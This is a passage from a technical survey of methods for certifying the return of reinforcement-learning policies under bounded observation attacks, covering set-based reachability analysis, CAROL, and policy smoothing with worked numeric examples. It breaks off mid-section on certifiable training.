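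A different argument gives a smaller bound. Imagine running the policy with and without the attack, using shared random numbers so that both runs choose the same action as often as possible. If they are in the same state, they agree with probability at least 1 − d. Counting steps from 0, they have agreed on every action up to and including step t with probability at least (1 − d)^(t+1), and only a disagreement can change the reward. Summing the discounted differences for rewards between 0 and 1 gives

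loss ≤ d / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd)]

| Largest change in action probabilities, d | Bound of Zhang and colleagues | Bound from shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 99.0 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 91.7 |

The second bound never exceeds 100, but it is still severe. It is exact for some environments, such as one where the agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action and nothing afterwards, so no better bound is possible from d alone. If a false reading can change the action 1% of the time, the policy may actually lose half its value. A stronger guarantee requires knowing what a wrong action does in the particular environment. Zhang and colleagues use their bound mainly as a reason to penalise changes in the policy during training.

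### The branching problem

In a deterministic environment, certifying the action at every step also guarantees the return, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested. Pong games start randomly, and checking every possible start is impractical even for their fully certified agent.

At steps without a certificate, one could simulate every action the attacker might cause. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, this takes mⁿ trajectories (the paper's appendix prints nᵐ, apparently by mistake). Twenty steps with two actions each require 1,048,576 trajectories, whereas the printed formula would give 400. Ten uncertified steps for a robot with 11 possible headings require almost 26 billion trajectories.

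The number n isn't fixed in advance either, because an episode with one uncertified step on its normal course could have dozens after a wrong action.

The worst-case Bellman equation merges trajectories that reach the same state, so the computation in each sweep grows with the number of states rather than the number of paths. Wu and colleagues search a tree of trajectories in Atari games, using noise-based certificates to limit the possible actions. In continuous control, two trajectories almost never reach exactly the same state, and even one uncertified step can have infinitely many possible actions.

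### Following a set of states

The alternative is to follow all the trajectories together as a set. The program begins with a set that contains every possible starting state and repeats five operations:

1. Enlarge the set of true states by the radius, to cover every possible reading.
2. Bound the policy's actions over those readings.
3. Pass the true states and the actions through a model of the environment, to bound the next states.
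4. Find the lowest reward that any of these combinations could earn, and add it to a running total.
5. Use the set of next states as the starting set for the next step.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the underlying calculation for a controller that reads the true state. It combines the controller π and the environment f into one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and uses a neural network verifier to bound that function's output over a set of states. The exact set of next states is generally intractable to compute, so the computed set may include unreachable states but must not omit any reachable ones. Repeating the step gives a sequence of sets called a reachable tube. To include sensor error, one can replace π(x) with π(x + e) and treat the error e as another bounded input.

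If the program follows a set of possible states instead of individual trajectories, a 200-step episode takes 200 set calculations rather than an exponential number of trajectory calculations. The sets may include extra states that can't actually occur. These don't make the result unsound, but the program has no way to separate them from the real ones, so it must follow their successors too.

When a policy has discrete actions, the proof can fail even if every action the policy might take is safe. Suppose the robot passes a pedestrian on the left after some readings and on the right after others. Both manoeuvres are safe, but a single box around the two next positions also contains the pedestrian. Keeping two separate boxes avoids this, but if many steps require a split, the number of boxes grows exponentially again.

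### Why the sets grow

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. Its controller reads x + e, where the error e is at most 0.1 in either direction, and steers back by half the measured distance:

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e)

The vehicle starts within 0.1 of the centre. Combining the two terms in x gives x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e. If r is the largest possible distance from the centre at one step, the largest possible distance at the next step is 0.5r + 0.05. This equals 0.1 when r = 0.1, so the vehicle stays within 0.1 of the centre at every step.

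An interval method that bounds the action separately gets a different result. The steering correction can be as large as 0.5(r + 0.1) in either direction, and adding this to the range of x gives r + 0.5(r + 0.1) = 1.5r + 0.05.

| Step | Radius if the method tracks the link between state and action | Radius if it ignores the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
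| 3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.42 |

The second column of radii allows the vehicle to be on the far right while its controller steers as if it were on the far left. An error of 0.1 could not cause that once the set is much wider than 0.1. The method treats the controller's correction as a further disturbance. Apart from the sensor's contribution, each step therefore enlarges the set by half when it should shrink it by half. After ten steps the computed radius is 11.4.

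Suppose the reward at each step is 1 − |x′|. Over five steps, the tracked sets guarantee a return of 4.5, which is exactly what the worst sequence of errors produces. The untracked sets guarantee only 1.54. Tracking also gives a result for episodes of any length, because the first set contains all its own successors. Control theorists call such a set invariant. Once a program has found one, it needs to compute no further steps to prove that the vehicle never leaves the set.

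Boxes can grow even when the method handles the controller exactly. Suppose the environment rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box about 1.41 times as wide to contain it. After eight steps the state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times its original width. Shapes that can rotate with the state avoid this growth, but they take more computation.

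Splitting a set can also help. In the lane example, following the left and right halves of the starting interval separately reduces the radius after one step from 0.2 to 0.15, even if the method ignores the link. The benefit lasts only with further splits, and in several dimensions the number of pieces multiplies.

### CAROL

In most reinforcement learning, the agent has no formula for the environment, so a program cannot use one to compute where a set of states leads. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) train a neural network to predict the next state and use it in place of the formula. Their framework, CAROL, then applies abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. They describe it as the first framework to guarantee robustness over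 an episode with continuous states and actions.

The paper illustrates the calculation with an environment it knows exactly. The state starts at 1, the policy outputs its reading as the action, and the sensor error is at most 0.5. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages zero. Leaving out the noise, the bounds for two steps are:

| Quantity | First step | Second step |
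|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Reading and action | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The return lies between 4 and 8, compared with 6 for accurate readings. Intervals are exact here, since an adversary can reduce the return to 4 by lowering both readings by 0.5. In this environment a lower state and a lower action both reduce the result, so the worst cases can occur together. Intervals overstate the danger for the lane controller, which subtracts its action from the state. This is a serious limitation because most controllers are meant to correct deviations.

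Using a learned model of the environment, CAROL samples a starting state and follows it for T steps. At each step it bounds the readings, then the actions, then the next states, and widens the box of next states by ε_E, a measured limit on the model's error. It repeats this for several starting states and averages the lower bounds on reward. The result bounds the expected return under the worst-case adversary, averaged over the environment's randomness, so a single unlucky episode can fall below it.

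The limit ε_E covers a prediction with probability 1 − δ_E, which is 90% in the main experiments. Yang and colleagues measure it on a fifth of their data that they keep out of the model's training. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true worst-case return R satisfies

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ)C

Here R̂ is the computed average, N is the number of sampled runs, and Var is the variance of the bound across runs. With 25 runs and 95% confidence, the second term subtracts about 0.89 standard deviations.

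The last term accounts for predictions that miss by more than ε_E. At δ_E = 0.1, C is multiplied by 0.65 for ten steps and 0.88 for twenty. C itself depends on the largest error the model could make anywhere and on how strongly the model and the policy magnify differences in their inputs. If the product of the two magnification factors is 2, C includes a multiplier of 1,013 at ten steps and about a million at twenty. Even these multipliers may be too low, because the proof appears to account for a state error only through its effect on the action, although the model also takes the state as a direct input.

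The certified values in the experiments are R̂, before subtracting either term. They include the measured error limit at each step, but a full guarantee for the real environment would also need C, which test predictions cannot establish. The theorem also requires the 90% to hold in any state an attack leads to, while the test data come from ordinary runs. The first version of the paper, *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates*, set ε_E to zero when measuring certified performance, so those results applied only to the learned model. The later version includes the measured error and reports that assuming a perfect model raises the certified values without changing the general trend.

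CAROL also uses its bounds in training. It alternates between improving the model on real experience and improving the policy, mostly on simulated experience from the model. The policy's loss includes a penalty when the gap between its ordinary reward and its certified worst case exceeds a chosen limit, and the penalty's weight rises while the gap is too large. Training uses fast interval bounds and looks only one step ahead. A training step takes about twice as long as in the ordinary algorithm.

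### What CAROL certified

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained with a radius of 0.05 or 0.075 but computed the main certificates at a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, using CROWN instead of the interval bounds from training.

Averaged over 25 starting states, CAROL's certified reward per step was higher than that of MBPO, the ordinary algorithm it builds on, but the bounds became weaker as the number of steps grew. CAROL no longer gave a good bound at ten steps on Ant or at twenty on HalfCheetah. In these simulations, ten steps last half a second and twenty last one second. A full episode has 1,000 steps, so the certificates cover only the start of a run.

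Some other policies had no usable bound because the verifier returned no valid number. To compare training methods fairly, the researchers also trained five separate environment models on data from random policies and certified every policy with them. CAROL again had the best certified performance, though it was slightly lower than with its own model. This comparison somewhat favours CAROL, since the other methods limit changes at single steps and don't train for a certified return.

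The rewards under attack are easier to compare with other work, but they aren't certificates. They come from 100 full episodes in which an attack chose readings within the training radius that changed the action as much as possible.

| Task | Radius | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked | Best other robust method, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,290 | 3,201 | 3,214 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 5,697 | 5,362 | 5,327 |
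| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 5,822 | 3,962 | 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,784 | 3,774 | 4,444 |

The differences on Hopper and Ant are small compared with the variation between episodes. HalfCheetah's clean reward had a standard deviation of 2,402, so its average is also uncertain. Stronger attacks also exist: Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that one of their robustly trained Hopper policies scored 3,443 points under this attack but only 1,236 under another.

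The researchers also plotted the reward under attack beside the certified bound for individual starting states. The bound was always lower, as it should be, and the gap widened with the number of steps. They suggest two explanations: the attack may miss the worst case, and errors in the bounds and the model may accumulate. The lane example shows how large the accumulated error can be even with a perfect model.

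### Reachability analysis of neural controllers

Control engineers compute similar sets to prove that a system stays safe, usually from known equations of motion. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), several early methods for neural controllers combined existing tools, with one program bounding the network's output and another following the physical system. These methods often had large over-approximation errors. Passing only a range of actions from one program to the other would lose the link between state and action, as in the lane example. Established packages such as CORA and JuliaReach have since added algorithms for neural networks.

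*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses Taylor models to represent both the controller's actions and the system's motion. A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. At each decision, the method uses CROWN to express the controller's action as a Taylor model, then holds that action constant and follows the equations of motion until the next decision. If the state and the action are written in terms of the same variables, a correction in the action can cancel a deviation in the state. The error intervals can still grow over a long run.

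Forward analysis follows all possible states, including many far from any dangerous state. Backward analysis starts from the dangerous states and finds which earlier states could lead to them. If the two sets don't overlap, the system is safe over the period covered. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines both directions and reports better performance on systems with nonlinear dynamics, for which even forward analysis remains difficult.

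Another approach is to choose a controller that is easier to analyse. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many regions and can be described exactly as a logic circuit. The program can then follow boxes of states without approximating a network's activations. When the method, ReachECO, fails to prove safety over several steps, it uses the failure to find which decisions need changing and patches that part of the circuit. This could help with the robot in the narrow passage, where the useful repair is to change the earlier decision to enter it.

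Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a continuous-time relative of the worst-case Bellman equation, computes for each state how close the system could come to failure under the worst disturbances, without following sets forward. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies it to controllers that don't know their state exactly. The method doesn't accumulate errors from boxes, but its standard form computes values on a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, cartpole's four variables need 100 million grid points, and Hopper's 11 inputs would need 10²².

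## Certifying the return by adding noise to observations

Smoothing adds random noise to every observation before the agent acts. A theorem then limits how much a small perturbation can change the probability of any outcome. Applying the theorem only requires running many noisy episodes without an attack and recording their returns. Smoothing therefore doesn't need a formula or a learned model for the environment, unlike a program that follows sets of states, whose bounds also loosen as the sets grow. However, the agent always acts on worse information than its sensors provide.

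### Acting on a noisy copy

Suppose a sensor places the pedestrian 2 metres ahead, and the agent adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. The policy receives a random position centred on 2 metres, or on 2.1 metres if an attacker shifts the reading by 0.1 metres. Only 8% of the area under one bell curve lies outside the other, so the shift can't change the probability of any action by more than 8 percentage points, whatever the policy does with the position. Without the noise, the same shift would always change the action of a policy that switches from turning to going straight at 2.05 metres.

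A better bound exists for outcomes that are already likely. Suppose the agent avoids a collision with probability p under the noise alone, and the attacker shifts the reading by a distance B. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the shift lowers p the most if the agent succeeds on exactly the noisy readings that the shift makes rarer relative to the others. With Gaussian noise, these are all the readings on one side of a boundary perpendicular to the shift.

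Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If the agent succeeds whenever the noise in the direction of the shift is below σΦ⁻¹(p), it succeeds with probability p when there is no attack. The shift moves the centre towards the boundary by B, and the probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

No other policy with the same p can do worse. The formula doesn't contain the number of inputs or any property of the network, so smoothing works for large image networks that bound propagation handles poorly.

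### An attacker who adapts

Researchers had used this bound for image classifiers since 2019. A classifier receives one image, so the attacker chooses one shift, and the noisy image follows the same Gaussian around a new centre. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound fails if all the readings of an episode are joined into one long input, because the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use this at later steps. Suppose the attacker shifts the second reading up if the first noisy reading came out high, and down if it came out low. The two readings together no longer follow a Gaussian around a new centre, since part of the distribution has moved one way and part the other.

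The bound survives because of the limit on the total error. Let x_t be the attacker's error at step t, and let y_t be the total offset, meaning the error plus the noise. Take any complete record of an episode and compare its probability with and without the attack. Given the same noisy readings, the policy and the environment behave the same way in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the offsets. If the attacker uses his whole budget B, its logarithm is

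(x₁·y₁ + … + x_T·y_T)/σ² − B²/(2σ²)

Without an attack, y_t is pure noise, and x_t·y_t has a normal distribution with variance σ²‖x_t‖², whatever happened earlier. The attacker may decide during the episode how to divide the budget, but the squared errors always add up to B², so the variances add up to σ²B². The sum of x_t·y_t over the episode therefore has the same distribution as if the attacker had used the whole budget on the first reading. The worst case in the Neyman–Pearson lemma depends only on the distribution of the likelihood ratio, so the formula for a single shift applies to the whole episode.

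To prove this, Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing from randomness, because some fixed choice does at least as much harm as a random one does on average. Next they show that leaving budget unused doesn't help the attacker in the worst case. They then move the budget from the last attacked step to the step before it, and repeat this until all of it is in one coordinate of the first observation. The result, which they call an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, covers random environments and both discrete and continuous actions.

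The proof requires the agent to draw its noise after the attacker has chosen the error. An attacker who could predict the noise, perhaps by learning the seed of the random number generator, could choose the error accordingly, and the guarantee would fail.

### What is left under attack

The outcome in the theorem can be any event, such as a return above a threshold. The table gives the guaranteed probability of that event for three values of p.

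| Total budget, in units of σ | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.628 | 0.924 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 3.54 | 0.012 | 0.113 | 0.459 |

The last row corresponds to a limit of 0.05 on the error in each reading, which is a quarter of the noise level of 0.2. Over 200 steps, the total error can reach 0.05 × √200 = 0.707, or 3.54 times the noise level. If a policy met its threshold in 99% of noisy episodes, its guaranteed probability of meeting that threshold under these errors is only 0.113.

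To bound the expected return, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem at every threshold and add up the results. For example, suppose a cartpole agent under noise lasts at least 100 steps with probability 0.99 and the full 200 steps with probability 0.9. Its average return is at least 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.9 = 189. Under an attack with a budget of one σ, the two probabilities are still at least 0.908 and 0.611, so the average return is at least 90.8 + 61.1, or about 152.

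The certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can improve it without using more information about the task. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game. The policy takes the rewarded action if the first input, after noise, is below a cut-off, and an unrewarded one otherwise. If the cut-off is set so that the agent succeeds with probability p, an attacker who shifts that input by B reduces the probability of success to exactly the value in the formula.

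Most tasks are much less fragile than this game. In Pong, for example, a mistake in one round hardly affects the next. Suppose there are 21 independent rounds, each won with probability 0.99, and the attacker has a total budget of one σ. The theorem allows each round's probability to fall to 0.908, or about 1.7 more lost rounds in total. But the attacker can't use the whole budget in every round. If he divides it evenly, he has only 0.22σ per round, and each round's probability stays at or above 0.982. He then causes at most 0.16 more lost rounds, about a tenth of what the certificate allows for.

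### Results from policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues call their method policy smoothing. The agent draws one noise sample per step, so acting takes almost no extra computation. They tested it on cartpole, a Pong game that ends after one point, the first 250 steps of Freeway (an Atari game about crossing a busy road), and a continuous-action version of Mountain Car, in which a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill.

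On cartpole and one-round Pong, the agent with noise added to its observations was guaranteed a higher average return under any attack within the budget than an ordinary agent achieved under one particular attack. This is strong evidence that the certificates are useful on these tasks. They were not useful in full Pong, which ends when one player has 21 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that the budget needed to affect the average result grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the agent's tolerance for noise doesn't grow at all.

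They also attacked the smoothed agents, which still did much better than their certificates guaranteed. The certificates may be loose for these games, or the attack may have been weak. The attack has to plan against average Q-values, but the agent acts on one random draw of the noise, so an attack that succeeds on average may still fail at a given step.

### CROP's certificate for a single action

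CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, includes three certificates for two different policies. Under the first policy, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. This policy is deterministic apart from sampling error, so it can have an action certificate.

To find the radius, one rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values the network can output. If q₁ and q₂ are the rescaled averages for the best and second-best actions, the action provably stays the same for any error with an ℓ₂ norm below

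r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

The proof uses the fact that σΦ⁻¹(q) changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the observation. An error in the observation can lower the best action's value on this scale by at most the size of the error, and can raise the second-best action's value by at most the same amount. The best action therefore stays best as long as the error is smaller than half the gap between the two values.

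Suppose the pedestrian robot's Q-values lie between −0.25 and 1, and its two best headings average 0.75 and 0.5. The rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.6, so the radius is 0.29σ. If the designer knew only that the values lie between −1 and 2, the same averages would give a radius of 0.11σ. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from sample episodes and clip any output outside it. An estimate that is too narrow changes the policy slightly but doesn't make the certificate wrong.

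In Pong, the radius is low while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows after the opponent returns it, and is highest as the ball approaches the agent's paddle, when one action is much better than the others. The certificate is therefore strongest when a mistake would matter most, and at many of the steps without a certificate, the choice of action makes little difference.

The averaged policy is slow. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of the observation per decision, which took 2 to 9 seconds on a graphics processor. Even with that many samples, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence gives each average a margin of error of 1.2% of the range of possible values. The method therefore can't certify an action unless its average is higher than every other action's by at least 2.4% of that range.

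### CROP's bounds on the whole episode

The second certificate applies to the same randomised policy as Kumar and colleagues' certificate, with one noise draw per step. Wu and colleagues convert their per-step limit of ε into a total limit of ε√H and give two bounds based on it.

The first bound subtracts 0.80 × (ε√H/σ) times the range of possible returns from the average return. When ε√H reaches 1.25σ, it subtracts the entire range and so guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues themselves call it too loose for practical use.

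The second is about percentiles. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile under noise alone, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

If ε√H equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the recorded returns. This bound doesn't need the range of returns, and in the experiments it was much closer to the returns under attack.

Both proofs assume that the sequence of errors is fixed before the episode begins, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends the percentile bound to adaptive attackers. Any attacker who obeys the limit at each step also stays within a total budget of ε√H, and applying the theorem with that budget to the event "the return is at most y" gives the same formula.

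### Searching over the actions an attacker could cause

The third certificate uses the averaged policy and gives a lower bound on the return, rather than on its average or a percentile. Wu and colleagues extend the action radius to a list of radii by comparing the best action with the second, third and later ones. For each error size, the list gives the only actions an attacker could cause.

The search begins with the episode that occurs without an attack. At each state, it computes how large an error would have to be to cause each alternative action, and stores these sizes in a queue. It then takes the smallest size from the queue, follows the corresponding action to the end of the episode, and adds the sizes it finds along the way to the queue. The lowest return found so far is the certified bound for errors smaller than the next size in the queue. If rewards can't be negative, the search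 can abandon a branch as soon as its return reaches the current minimum.

This requires an environment where taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Otherwise, a simulated branch wouldn't cover what might happen in a real episode. The program must also be able to return to an earlier state and try another action. Wu and colleagues meet these conditions by fixing the random seed of the Atari games. The resulting bound covers only the starting state they searched from.

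Repeatable dynamics also make the underlying task less realistic. Kumar and colleagues used a version of the Atari games in which the duration of an action varies randomly. They point out that without this variation, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, so no attack on the observations could affect it.

The search takes exponential time in the worst case, and runs took from a few hours to five days. Wu and colleagues limited the search to 200 steps on the Atari games and to 10 steps on cartpole and on Highway, a driving simulation whose episodes last at most 30 steps.

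The certificate's overall confidence depends on how many states an attacker could affect. With 95% confidence at each of N such states, Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as 0.95ᴺ, which is 0.60 for ten states and 0.006 for a hundred. They argue that N is usually small because attackers can alter only a few steps, but their definition allows an error at every step. Requiring higher confidence at each state would solve most of this problem. An overall confidence of 95% over a hundred states requires 99.95% at each, and with 10,000 samples this increases the Hoeffding margin only from 1.2% to 1.9% of the range.

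### What CROP certified

Wu and colleagues certified nine training methods or defences on Pong, Freeway, cartpole and Highway, but tested CARRL only on cartpole and Highway because it requires few inputs. On Freeway, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, RADIAL had the largest certified radii at noise levels up to σ = 1, and its radius reached 1.6 at that level. For comparison, changing all 100,800 values of a full colour frame by 1/255 gives an ℓ₂ error of 1.25. On Pong, the best method was the version of Zhang and colleagues' training that uses convex relaxations.

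The search gave these lower bounds on the Freeway score over 200 steps:

| Training method | Largest error per step | Noise σ | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, convex relaxations | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, convex relaxations | 0.001 | The larger values tested | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

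More noise therefore doesn't always give a better guarantee. In many cases the certified score equalled the score under an actual attack, which proves that the bound was exact for that starting state. On Pong, the search certified a score above zero only for small errors and low noise. For this search Wu and colleagues stopped counting lost balls as negative points, so that it could abandon branches early. (The paper gives Freeway as the modified game, but only Pong has a ball.)

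### Bounds from the distance between distributions

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) took a more general approach, according to Li and colleagues. Its method, ReCePS, bounds the expected return directly instead of working one threshold at a time.

Let P be the probability distribution of noisy episodes without an attack, and Q the distribution with one. A φ-divergence measures how far apart they are by averaging φ(Q/P) over P, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The method finds a limit D on the divergence that any allowed attack can cause, then minimizes the expected return over all distributions within that limit. This minimum is a sound lower bound on the expected return under attack, but it may be loose because some of these distributions can't result from any attack.

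This set contains infinitely many distributions, but the dual problem has only two unknowns, λ > 0 and μ. If G is the return, the lowest expected return is at least

λ(μ − E[φ*(μ + D − G/λ)])

where the average E is over unattacked noisy episodes and φ*(x) is the largest value of xy − φ(y) for y ≥ 0. Every permitted choice of λ and μ gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the exact minimum over the set. Li and colleagues choose the two numbers with a small sample of episodes and then compute the bound with a larger one.

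The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of φ. For ℓ₁ budgets, Li and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. At a budget of one σ this is 0.383, so an outcome with probability 0.99 is guaranteed to keep a probability of only 0.607. An error's ℓ₂ norm is never larger than its ℓ₁ norm, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers the same attacks and guarantees 0.908. For ℓ₂ budgets, Li and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, which averages the amount by which Q exceeds θ times P (with a constant correction when θ is below 1). With θ set to about 6.2, it also gives 0.908 in this example.

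### Returns with a penalty for risk

Li and colleagues extend these bounds from the average return to

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

where a negative β gives bad episodes extra weight. Suppose the return is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.9, while the risk-averse value at β = −0.6 is 0.868. As β approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average.

Policies trained with different values of β were each certified using several other values. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the certified bounds improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. This happened even when the certificate was for the ordinary average return. Cartpole showed a similar pattern.

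A third task, in which the agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out over time, suggests a reason. An early repair costs 2 and a repair after failure costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Li and colleagues argue that the agent is then more likely to make the same decision when its reading is wrong. If the threshold is too low, the agent pays for too many repairs.

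The large attack budgets limit what one can conclude from Lunar Lander. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the budgets went up to 1, or 20 standard deviations. At a budget of 0.25, even an outcome with probability 0.9997 without an attack is guaranteed a probability of only 0.06 under attack. At larger budgets, the distributions with and without the attack hardly overlap, so the certificate depends almost entirely on the lowest return assumed possible. Li and colleagues report that risk-averse training helped most at larger budgets, so it is unclear how much of that advantage reflects resistance to attack.

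### Is attacking the first reading enough?

To compute the limit D, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They cite Mu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues for this assumption, and add that an early error affects everything that follows.

Kumar and colleagues prove that an attacker who can alter every reading never changes the probability of any outcome by more than an attack on the first reading alone could in the worst possible environment. In a given environment, the first reading need not be the most harmful one to attack. In Pong, a false ball position matters far more when the ball is near the paddle than at the start of the game, so a certificate that covered only attacks on the first reading would be of little use.

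For ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ budgets, however, the certificates don't need the assumption. A φ-divergence depends only on the distribution of the ratio Q/P, and by the earlier argument, this distribution is the same for every fixed strategy that uses the full ℓ₂ budget. Randomizing the strategy or using less of the budget can't increase the divergence. The limit computed for the first reading therefore holds for attacks spread over the whole episode. It also holds for an ℓ₁ budget, because bounding the ℓ₁ norm bounds the ℓ₂ norm.

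The argument fails for norms with p above 2, which the paper's general formulation includes but its experiments don't. Under these norms, an attacker can achieve a larger total ℓ₂ error by spreading the budget over many readings. For p = 4 and 200 steps, the largest ℓ₂ error is 3.8 times the largest from changing the first reading alone, so a certificate for such a budget would have to use the larger figure.

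### How many episodes it takes

The probability p in the theorem is never known exactly, so Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate and used a 95% confidence lower limit on p. This uncertainty comes from sampling and is separate from the worst-case treatment of the attacker.

The number of sampled episodes also limits how large a budget anyone can certify. If all 10,000 episodes succeed, the 95% lower limit on p is 0.9997, and the guaranteed probability falls to one half at a budget of 3.43σ. A million successful episodes would raise that budget to only 4.53σ. CROP's percentile bound is similarly limited. With 10,000 episodes, its bound on the median return over 500 steps can cover an error of at most about 0.15σ at each step.

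The certificate also depends on the statistical method. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to bound the probabilities for all thresholds at once, which subtracts the same margin from every estimate. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.012, so p is at most 0.988 even if every episode succeeds. On cartpole, they instead estimated the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately, with a stricter confidence level for each estimate. This raises the maximum p to 0.9992, and in practice it improved the certificates slightly.

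Wu and colleagues suggest comparing the bounds at several noise levels and choosing the level with the highest bound. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one of six is wrong could be as high as 30%, so the highest may not hold with 95% confidence. Recomputing the bound from new episodes at the chosen noise level would restore the stated confidence.

### What the noise costs

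The certificate depends on B/σ, so doubling the noise doubles the certifiable budget if the agent performs equally well, but agents usually perform worse with more noise. On Freeway, agents trained with RADIAL or with Zhang and colleagues' methods kept their ordinary scores at noise levels up to 4, which is four times the full range of a pixel. The scores of an ordinary DQN, and of agents trained on random noise or attacked images, fell quickly. On Pong, most agents could tolerate noise levels of only 0.01 to 0.03.

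Part of the difference comes from the number of inputs. An object in an image covers many pixels, and a network can average out independent noise across them, but cartpole has only four inputs. A noise level of 0.2 typically shifts the measured angle by about 11 degrees, and the task ends when the pole tilts by 12. An agent that reads several frames, like the main cartpole agent of Kumar and colleagues, can reduce this error by combining them. Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training so that the agent learns to act on poor readings.

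Long episodes make the trade-off harder. To keep a guarantee of 0.908 against errors of up to 0.1 at each of 200 cartpole steps, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, or 81 degrees in the angle. It would still have to succeed in 99% of its episodes with that noise. In Pong, changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 for 100 steps adds up to a total change of 3.3 times the pixel range. That is more than a hundred times the noise that most of Wu and colleagues' Pong agents could tolerate.

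## Training a policy whose worst case can be proved

A certificate depends on both the network and the method that analyses it. Smoothing needs a policy that still performs well on noisy observations, and bounding methods need a network whose computed output range stays narrow over the perturbation set. Ordinary training rarely produces either, because it reduces a loss computed only from unperturbed observations. Several methods change this loss to make the trained policy easier to certify.

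### Why ordinary networks give weak bounds

An ordinary DQN that wins Pong 21–0 loses 21–0 when an attack shifts each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The attack changes which action the DQN ranks highest, and no bounding method could certify an action that the attack changes.

Bounds can also be useless for a policy that resists attacks. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary Pong agent with A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. The agent still won 21–0 under attacks of 3/255. But it lost 21–0 when they computed bounds at a radius of only 1/255 and made it take the lowest-rated action that the bounds allowed at each step.

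The two-unit network from the earlier examples shows how a bound can be this loose. Q(wait) = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4 equals 0.6 for every x between 0.1 and 0.9, but interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 1.4. A second network, with zero weights on h₁ and h₂ and a constant of 0.6, has the same Q-value at all these states, and its interval bound is exact. Both networks have the same ordinary loss at these states. If the loss also includes the width of the computed range, the second network has the lower loss. Gradient descent can reduce this width because it is a function of the weights.

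### Penalising a change of action

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty of this kind to the DQN loss and call the result SA-DQN. For a training state s with greedy action a*, the penalty is

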